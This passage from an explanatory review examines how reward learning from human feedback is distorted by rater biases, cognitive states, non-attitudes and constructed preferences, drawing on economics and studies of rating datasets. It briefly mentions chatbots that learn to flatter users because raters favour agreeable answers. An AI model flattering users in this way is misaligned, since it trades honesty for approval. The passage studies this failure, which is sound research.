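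Biases of the kind in the Linda question are one systematic influence on raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state is another, because it can push judgments in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and can do so across many raters who share the same working conditions. A reward model is then likely to learn the shift. To correct for it, developers would need to know something about the raters as well as the answers.

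### A gym membership and two sets of rewards

More recent work on hyperbolic discounting has found a limit on what a correct bias model can do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a person who can join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. The person divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives.

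Before the person buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a resolute type, who keeps to the original plan and exercises.

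A second naive person discounts in the same way but gets a reward of 1 from owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and expects no benefit from it. For this person too, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 at the gym. The two people will therefore behave identically however long anyone watches them, even if their choices are noisy. But without discounting, the first would be best off exercising, with a total of 13, and the second would be best off buying the membership and going home.

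Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps. In these environments, a learner with the right discounting model and unlimited data still can't tell what the person would do under a discount function that treats the next step differently. This includes the most important case here, where the observer wants to know what the person would choose without the bias.

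The learner in the lunch example avoided this problem because it assumed that only the two meals had any reward. If Alice might also enjoy the walk or ordering ahead, the learner would need further assumptions or observations from other settings. It therefore relied on an assumption about what Alice cares about, as well as a model of her bias, to recover the values 6 and 10.

### Revealed mistakes

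Economists have developed the same idea to judge which policies are good for people who make mistakes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that people's behaviour can reveal their preferences even when they fail to act on them. Their method starts from a weak assumption, usually that people prefer more money to less, which lets an economist infer people's beliefs from their bets. The economist then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities and, if they differ, looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour in other settings.

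Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row. A person can bet on heads, which has a 55 per cent chance of paying a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, which has a 45 per cent chance of paying a dollar if tails comes up. The person bets on tails. It is more plausible that this person thinks tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy, than that they enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, although an economist could explain the bet that way.

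Knowing that the person commits the gambler's fallacy then helps to reveal a preference. After the same six heads, the person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the person asks for the reverse. Both times, the person assigns blueberries to the side that seems more likely to them, and so prefers blueberries. Without knowing about the fallacy, an observer would find these choices erratic.

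Critics object that this method needs assumptions that no choice could confirm. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary revealed preference theory needs them too. Choices can't rule out that a person would be happier having a painful death imposed on them than a cake, because how much they like an outcome might depend on whether they had a choice. Economists dismiss this possibility because it is absurd, not because of anything they have observed. The reply is fair, but it shows only that both sides rely on assumptions, not that every assumption about mistakes is equally safe.

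Köszegi and Rabin give an example in which the preference we infer depends on which mistake we assume the person made. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and says that this is what she wants, but during labour she asks for them. She has clearly mispredicted her own choice. She may have been unable to appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, in which case the later choice serves her better. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out what she wanted, in which case the earlier choice does. Köszegi and Rabin think economists can look for predictions on which the two explanations differ, as they do with other rival theories. Some economists reject the idea that there is a rational agent inside the person whose wishes a theory of mistakes could uncover.

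Sometimes people identify their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked experimental subjects which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters pointed out conflicts between the choices and the rules. Many subjects revised their choices to fit the rules, so the original choices were mistakes by their own standards rather than an observer's. Choices made after experience may also reveal preferences. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) infers a person's preferences by assuming that mistakes disappear once the person has tried the options.

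### Welfare without hidden preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, aim to give policy advice about people who choose inconsistently without making claims about their underlying objectives. They call one option unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. They count a move from the second to the first as an improvement only in that case. They prove that these judgments never form a cycle, however inconsistent the person's choices are. If the person chose an option under conditions the analyst accepts as a guide, no alternative available at the time counts as an improvement on it.

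The method requires distinguishing the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, so a meal when hungry and the same meal when full count as different options. They treat the time of choice as a condition. If it changes what the person picks, they report a conflict and don't try to explain it away.

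That leaves Alice's case undecided, because she sometimes picks the café meal and sometimes the doughnut, and so chooses neither unambiguously over the other. Some people would trust the choice she makes at home, away from temptation, while others would trust the one she makes at the door, where she can smell the doughnuts and knows what she would be giving up. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They allow an analyst to leave out choices that shouldn't count, for example because the situation confused or manipulated the person, but they want the analyst to state the reason openly and, where possible, justify it by objective criteria.

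## The view that a learned reward describes a whole cognitive state

Analysts can correct only for the influences they have thought to model, and common reward-learning methods model very few. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the output of these methods reflects a person's whole cognitive state, and that "preference" is the wrong word for it.

### One reward function for each state of mind

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, *R(s, a, s′)*, which scores taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s′*. Carroll and colleagues add a label θ for the person's cognitive state and write *R*<sub>θ</sub>*(s, a, s′)*, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. In one of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she gives a nudge a reward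 of −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she gives it a reward of 100, even for hypothetical occasions when she is tired.

They chose these numbers as plausible results of reward learning, for example from asking Diana in each state to put a value on every possible step. Similarly, they informally define a person's reward function under cognitive state θ as whatever the state-of-the-art reward learning technique returns when applied to the person in that state to learn how the person would currently evaluate any step.

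Reward functions defined in this way will change over time. Carroll and colleagues mention the extreme case of applying a method to the same person twice, 80 years apart. But the reward function could also change within a few hours if the person eats lunch or hears bad news and the method doesn't account for it.

### How everything else gets in

The argument starts from two assumptions that reward learning generally makes, that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula and that they have full information about their options. Neither is true of real people. The usual methods have no separate terms for biases, moods, cravings or mistaken beliefs, so when these affect a person's choices, the methods can fit those choices only by changing the reward. Even inattention changes the learned reward, because if distraction lowers a person's β from 1 to 0.5, a method that fixes β at 1 learns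 only half the true difference in reward between two options.

Carroll and colleagues give four examples of what a learner might wrongly conclude. One is that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Suppose a player keeps reaching positions with two possible moves, a sound one with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a blunder with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that winning is worth 5 more than losing to someone who wants to win, and 5 less to someone who wants to lose. With β = 1, the formula predicts that a player who wants to win will blunder 12 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose 88 per cent. A beginner who doesn't notice the danger might blunder in six of ten such positions. A learner that started with even odds would then put them at about 55 to 1 that the beginner wants to lose.

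Another example is clickbait. A click reflects what a reader expected from the headline, and the reader may think much less of the article. A recommender system that treats clicks as reward will still infer that people prefer clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' model of this case, clickbait gets a higher reward at first but disillusions the reader, who then gives later recommendations lower rewards. The reader's false expectation and its correction therefore both affect the reward.

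The remaining examples are Evans and colleagues' case of someone who eats a doughnut after saying they wouldn't want one, and the chatbot that flatters its users. Even a learner that predicts well may misinterpret the doughnut choice. Evans and colleagues make this point about a smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. Flattery is less clear-cut, because raters who choose answers that agree with them may be making a mistake or may simply enjoy agreement. The chess example is stronger, because anyone could settle the question by asking the beginner.

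Some methods represent other factors separately from the reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists several that deal with mistaken beliefs, including one that jointly infers a person's reward function and beliefs about how the world works. Carroll and colleagues know of such work, and their claim is about the methods in general use. But a narrower form of the argument still holds for more advanced methods, because a learned reward includes every systematic influence that the method doesn't model separately. A learner that allowed for Alice's impatience on the way to the café, but not for her hunger, would count the hunger as a taste for whatever she ate.

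### "Cognitive state" and "instantaneous preference"

Many AI researchers who write about "reward" or "utility" assume, without defending the choice, that people's values can be described as preferences, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Carroll and colleagues consider keeping the word "preference" by saying that someone who has just eaten has an "instantaneous" preference against food, but they call this "more disingenuous" than talking about cognitive states. They argue that the neutral term "cognitive states" lets readers decide where to draw the heatedly disputed lines between preferences, values, beliefs and visceral states.

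The doughnut example suggests a more practical reason to use the term "cognitive state". A meal would change the hungry eater's choice, and a fact would change the misinformed eater's, while the tempted eater might welcome help in resisting. Giving all three the same instantaneous preference is consistent, but it wrongly suggests that the same thing would help them all. "Cognitive state" doesn't distinguish the three cases either, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a complete answer.

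Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the word "preference" and divide it into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They treat the effects of hunger and arousal as changes in preference. This use of the word isn't deceptive, since calling a craving a short-term want makes it clear that it isn't a value. But a learned reward gives each option a single number, and the number doesn't show which layer it came from. The scheme also has no separate layer for false beliefs.

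*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also defends the word "preferences", on different grounds. In human psychology, reward is only one part of the total value a person places on an outcome. IRL recovers the total, so strictly speaking it recovers preferences and not the reward function that helped produce them. This agrees with much of what Carroll and colleagues say, because both treat the learned number as the joint result of several influences. But it doesn't fit the case of the chess beginner, who places a low total value on losing when the learner inferred a high one.

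### Two routes to a true reward function

Researchers could instead define a person's reward function as what the person truly wants and treat every other influence as measurement error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that the designer of an AI system has a "true reward function" that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and treats a function fitted to people's choices as an approximation of it.

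Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has such a function. It would have to weigh Diana's evaluations when she is tired against her evaluations when she is energised, and they suspect that no weighting is unambiguously correct. For the sake of argument, they suppose that the function exists and ask how anyone could learn it. They see two possibilities, at least one of which would have to hold approximately. The learning method could recover the true function from biased and inconsistent feedback, or the person could give feedback that already agrees with it.

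The first requires an exact model of how people's feedback depends on what they truly want, including every bias. The Boltzmann formula is not that model, and Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard to write one by hand. They also don't expect anyone to learn it from behaviour, given the impossibility theorem and the limited success of attempts so far.

Progress on a single factor is more realistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what a human evaluator believes an AI system has done and using that model to interpret the evaluator's feedback. They work out how much ambiguity about the evaluator's values remains and when it disappears. They also relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. Their theory covers only beliefs, so an evaluator's irritation or fatigue would need a separate model.

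The second possibility resembles an old idea in ethics, the ideal observer, whose reactions are supposed to determine how things should be evaluated. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Brandt, who in 1959 described such observers as "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Roderick Firth had gone further in 1952, requiring them to be omniscient and able to perceive everything. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed aiming for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity's collective wishes, but the idea also applies to one person. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can enter any of these states, so nobody can collect feedback from someone in one.

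Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) have a more modest aim. In studies with human participants, they tested whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the assumed choice model, without changing the underlying reward function. Success would make the choice model more accurate, but it wouldn't put anyone in an ideal state, since a misinformed rater can follow the model perfectly and still give misinformed answers.

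These objections are strong against recovering a true reward function exactly, but weaker against getting close enough for a particular purpose. A developer can also combine the two routes by giving raters a lunch break, showing them the relevant facts and swapping the positions of the answers, then modelling the biases that are left. None of this requires omniscience, but whether it is enough depends on how badly the remaining errors distort the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) write in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that reward learning "seems ill-fated" if small errors in the model of a person can lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, because perfect models will never exist. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model of the bias was often good enough, although each simulated person had only one kind of bias.

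Carroll and colleagues doubt the hope that better approximations will eventually make the gap unimportant, because they know of no compelling proposal that would scale. This is a judgment about the field in 2024, and a good method could overturn it. They add that even perfect reward learning might find different reward functions at different times if the person had really changed. With imperfect methods, it is hard to tell such a change from a bias or mood that the method failed to model.

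### A definition that depends on the method

Carroll and colleagues think that changes in visceral states, satiation and beliefs should generally not count as changes in the reward function. If someone wants an AI system to behave differently only because they have learned a new fact, it seems "strange" to them to say that the person's reward function has changed. Yet under their definition it has changed whenever the method can't separate the belief from the rest of the person's cognitive state. They also give Diana different reward functions when she is tired and when she is energised, while allowing that her preferences may not have changed. They accept that this notion of reward change is "slightly unsatisfying", but they lack a better way to model it.

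This is consistent, because what should count as a change can differ from what a particular method can distinguish. But it makes a person's reward function depend on the researcher's tools. When Alice decides at the door of the doughnut shop, the standard formula puts the doughnut ahead by 2.67. A method that models her discounting and also uses her orders from home puts the café meal ahead by 4. If the second method became the state of the art, Alice's reward function would switch to favoring the café meal even though she hadn't changed. Including the method in the label, as in *R*<sub>*L*,θ</sub> for method *L*, would keep readers from mistaking a new method for a change of mind.

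The definition's dependence on the learning method has two advantages. It provides a term for whatever the learned reward describes, which is useful because developers train AI systems to pursue that reward. It also allows for different aims. Carroll and colleagues note that IRL would yield something like revealed preferences, while a method that tries to remove biases would come closer to "informed preferences", those a person would have with better information.

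Taken literally, though, the definition would mean that the method can never be wrong. The chess beginner's reward function would assign more reward to losing, because that is what the method returned. Carroll and colleagues don't believe this, since they call learned reward values "somewhat mis-specified". A value can be misspecified only by a standard other than the method's output, and their definition includes one, which is how the person would currently evaluate each step. A beginner asked in the middle of a game would prefer to win. The learned reward therefore depends on the beginner's cognitive state but misdescribes it. Nor can anyone infer the state from the reward, because the formula gives 1.1 for all five doughnut eaters, though each is in a different state.

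Chatbot training adds a further difficulty, because the ratings come from many people in many states. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the probability that a reward model is fitted to as an average over rater states *s*:

$$\bar p(a \text{ over } b) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,\sigma\big(r(a\mid s)-r(b\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Suppose half the choices between a doughnut and a salad come from hungry people, who pick the doughnut 75 per cent of the time, and half from people who have eaten and have no preference. The pooled share is 62.5 per cent, which gives the doughnut a lead of 0.51 in learned reward. The separate leads for the two groups are 1.1 and 0, so the pooled figure is wrong for both and slightly below their average of 0.55. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn a separate reward function for each state by grouping people in the same state. This requires knowing each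 person's state, and datasets of chatbot ratings usually contain no direct measure of it.

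## The view that there is often no settled preference to learn

Knowing a rater's state would help only if the rater had some view of the options in that state. On the most sceptical account, people often have none. They answer because someone asked, and their answer reflects either nothing or a judgement they formed on the spot. This account predates reward models by decades and grew out of political surveys and gambling experiments.

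### Opinions that change like coin flips

Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 study of American voters. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Perhaps the others had changed their minds. But if opinions drift gradually, someone's latest answer should resemble the one from two years ago more than the one from four years ago. Converse found that both predicted the latest answer equally well. That pattern fits a public made up of people with a fixed opinion and people who answer at random each time. If a share *s* has a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin, the proportion who take the same side twice is

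$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

For 13 in 20, this gives *s* = 0.3, so only 30 per cent would hold a real opinion. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate seemed to have a fixed view. Converse attributed the worse fit for other questions to a small group who really had changed their minds.

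Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers, so Converse picked out people who had raised an issue themselves during the interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that issue were much more stable, so the questions worked for people who cared. The answers of people without an opinion became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

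A reward learner has no category for raters without a settled preference. Suppose 30 per cent of raters firmly prefer answer A to answer B and the rest pick at random. A wins 65 per cent of the comparisons, and the Boltzmann formula gives it a reward 0.62 higher than B's. The formula would give the same difference if every rater slightly preferred A, so the random answers hide the fact that only a minority has a preference, and a strong one, though they don't reverse the ranking.

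### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can contradict themselves within a single session. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews this research. In one study, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
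|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, once in 12 | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. The prices set by that 87 per cent reversed the ranking implied by their choices. An experimenter can take money from someone who sticks to both rankings, without either bet being played, by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safer bet they prefer, and buying that back for less.

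The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They designed their experiments around 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals still appeared. Later work suggested that reversals happen because people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough, whereas people making a choice pay more attention to the chance of winning. In one study, replacing the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two cut the rate of reversals from 41 to 24 per cent.

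The effect also appears outside gambling. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. AI developers collect both comparisons and numerical scores, so the learned reward could depend on which they ask for.

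Slovic concludes that when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as a choice of career or surgical treatment, people construct their preferences while answering rather than look them up on a "master list". The claim is less plausible for familiar choices, such as whether to eat a doughnut when you have eaten them for years. Slovic and two colleagues think that economists and psychologists who ask people to put a price on clean air should see themselves as architects who help to build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one.

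Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals by having people trade repeatedly in markets with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This practice may have revealed a ranking these people had all along, but the penalties would also have taught consistency to people who started with no ranking. A better test would be to train some people by choosing and others by pricing, and see whether both groups arrive at the same ranking.

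### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the ratings used to train chatbots. In their notation, a rater may prefer one answer, prefer the other, or have no preference, written ∅. Having no preference differs from indifference, because someone who has compared two answers and found them equally good does have a view. The Boltzmann formula can represent indifference as a reward gap of 0, but it cannot represent ∅.

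A single rating can't show whether the rater has a preference, so one proposal is to ask again under different conditions. If a rater scores the same item very differently on another day, the rater may have no view of it. If the score changes when an equivalent question is worded differently, the rater probably constructed the answer on the spot. Scores that depend on the order of the items suggest that the rater was careless, and erratic answers to several questions about one value suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it.

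They sort ratings into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds scored chatbots' replies. Each row shows one person's scores for one reply, and the last column gives their classification of 44 inconsistent cases.

| Type | Source of the rating | Example | What developers should do | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
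| Constructed preference | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 1 |

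Asking the same question repeatedly won't reveal that a rater consistently interprets it in their own way. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency test and still disagree about which answer is more helpful, even if they agree on how informative and supportive each answer is. For these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

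### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by finding pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, so a few unreliable people can't account for the results.

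However, both counts include pairs that deserved different scores. Nearly all the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and a person can sensibly prefer one reply to another. In PluriHarms, the 673 cases came from seven pairs of requests, and the team judged that in four of these pairs one request was more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the team expected a consistent rater to do. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix gives 55 per cent for a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity.

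The 44 cases in the table are better evidence, because in each the same person scored the same reply from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. The gaps between scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain giving 10, 50 and 100 to one short greeting, although the rater might have been comparing it with whatever else was on the screen.

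The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 per cent of these cases, but the cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline ones differently. One of their criteria was whether they could imagine anybody having a stable preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes.

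The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. None of the 18 cases about opinions, contested values or set tasks was a non-attitude, and the team classified 13 of them as constructed preferences. They say that failures to measure real preferences are common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. In this sample, the failures on such questions occurred mostly because raters had competing considerations in mind, not because they had no view.

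PluriHarms allowed a test of wording, because three of its seven pairs made the same request in different words. In 17 per cent of these cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the other. Whether averaging helps depends on the pair:

| Request, in two wordings | Raters who shifted by more than 30 points | Average scores |
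|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 5% | 6 and 6 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |

The shifts cancelled out for the software requests but not for the reactor requests, so for the reactor requests a larger pool of raters would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have thought one of the reactor requests described a more reckless act.

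### Milder ratings from less consistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. They sorted the PluriHarms requests by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater *a* and type *t*, they compared the variance of the rater's scores within that type with the variance to expect from an equally large random selection of the same person's ratings:

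$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

A ratio well below 1 means a person gives similar scores to requests involving the same type of harm. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less grouping requests by type narrows the spread of scores. Most people's average ratio was below 1. The more consistent half of people rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers couldn't use them to screen for consistent raters in advance.

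The team then simulated a small project in which five raters voted on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. In an appendix, they count 17 requests whose label changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 whose label changed when only the less consistent half voted. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent.

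A more basic problem is that the ratio compares scores for different requests. Someone who gives 95 to every request about weapons will look consistent, while someone who sensibly gives 20 to a question about museum displays and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions will look inconsistent. People who see serious harm in anything on a sensitive topic would tend to have low ratios and high average ratings. This could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and mild ratings, even if nobody contradicted themselves.

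It is therefore unclear whether filtering removes bad data or just the more discriminating raters. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward models, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Inattention and noise

Bored or hurried raters might also produce scores like these. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, though they give no figures. They also point out that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, but variation with content doesn't rule out inattention, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question. They concede that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

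Raters may be inconsistent because they are inattentive or because they have no settled view. The difference may not matter much when they rate a greeting, because neither kind of rater provides anything worth learning. It matters more for contested questions, where better pay and more time should help if the cause is inattention, but raters with no settled view will be inconsistent even when attentive.

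The four types also explain why Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that extra noise terms are enough. A parameter for unreliable raters can reduce the weight of a non-attitude, but it can't fix an ambiguous question or a rater's confusion about the scale. This is a good reason to collect different data, and researchers can still use a richer noise model once they have it.

Collecting such data can be cheap. In one of their examples, ten thousand ratings at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250. They suggest letting raters answer "unsure" and leaving at least 20 other items between repeats, so that raters don't just remember their earlier score. Most widely used datasets have no repeated items, so nobody can run these checks on them.

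### The inner rational agent

A person who gives contradictory answers could still have a settled preference if the contradictions were mistakes that better reasoning would remove. Many behavioural economists assume this when they treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method, known as preference purification, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

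In one of their examples, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. Some economists propose fitting a model to the answers that allows for loss aversion and distorted perceptions of probability. The doctor would then set those two features to their "unbiased" values and use the resulting model to choose the treatment. Evans and colleagues' method for recovering rewards has much the same structure.

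According to Infante and colleagues, this method treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell of inattention, poor memory and weak will. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but nobody has explained what mental process produces them. One candidate for this agent is "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic responses. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect reflective thinking to produce consistent preferences by itself, since it probably evolved as an addition to the older, automatic processes.

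In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, which suggests a bias. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, and a model of the bias has to assume one or the other to correct for it.

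In another example, Joe picks whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner would make no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could invent one, but it would be odd to say that Joe already had that ranking.

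Suppose a reward learner watches Joe choose between cake and fruit, and 75 per cent of the time he takes the item in front, whichever it is. A model with a term for position would estimate the effect of position at 1.1 and the difference between cake and fruit at 0. It would predict Joe's choices correctly, but the 0 could mean either that he likes the two equally or that he has no ranking of them.

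Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks an expensive tariff because the prices are confusing has presumably made a mistake. We can judge that choice by the final bill, which is a standard outside the customer's head, but there is no comparable standard for choosing between cake and fruit, or between a balanced answer and a blunt one.

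### The welfare economists' replies

Hausman, who had defended purification, disputed the charges that it has no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about what purified preferences are. In their reply, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but maintain that his answer still relies on an inner rational agent.

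Another defence of purifying preferences doesn't assume that people have a flawless reasoner inside them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying preferences means making them meet a standard of coherence. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone can't determine what the mug is worth, because a person could coherently value it at $3.12 every time or at $7.12 every time.

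Other economists, such as Bernheim, avoid hidden preferences by working from choices alone. Infante and colleagues think Bernheim and Rangel's version still resembles purification, because it lets the analyst discard choices made while a person's reasoning was impaired. Thoma (2021) agrees with much of Sugden's criticism of hidden preferences, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can survive that criticism if economists rethink why choices should count.

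As with Alice's lunches, though, the framework would rank neither of Joe's options above the other. A reward model can't leave two options unranked, because it gives each one a score, and a system trained to maximise that score will act on even a tiny difference.

### Values without a ranking

People may have settled values even when they have no settled ranking of the options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that the resulting preferences don't fully capture those values and reasons. A ranking records which answer someone placed higher, but not whether they did so because it was kinder, more honest or easier to read.

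The person who gave 87 and then 54 to the neutral reply about Kanye West might have cared throughout about both balance and frankness. The reply was balanced but evasive, so the score would depend on which quality the person noticed. A reward model fitted to both scores would learn something close to their average, 70.5, but not the reason for either score. A developer who asked about balance and frankness separately might get stable answers to both.

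That would still leave the problem of combining the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A person could then have firm values but, like SuperReasoner, no overall ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

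People might also construct their answers when asked about standards. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They also suspect that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" would get different levels of support. Negotiation at least gives people time to hear objections and notice such conflicts, and people rating a chatbot's replies one after another rarely have that time.

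## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from biases

Even when a person has settled preferences, an observer may be unable to work them out. In the lunch example, a learner could tell how much Alice valued each meal because it knew how she discounted delays. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who must infer both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. They proved that such an observer cannot rule out any possible preferences from behaviour alone.

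### A person who always goes left

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, which is a rule giving the person's action in every situation. All the person's good reasoning, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

where π is the policy the person follows. The observer is assumed to know π and the environment perfectly, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

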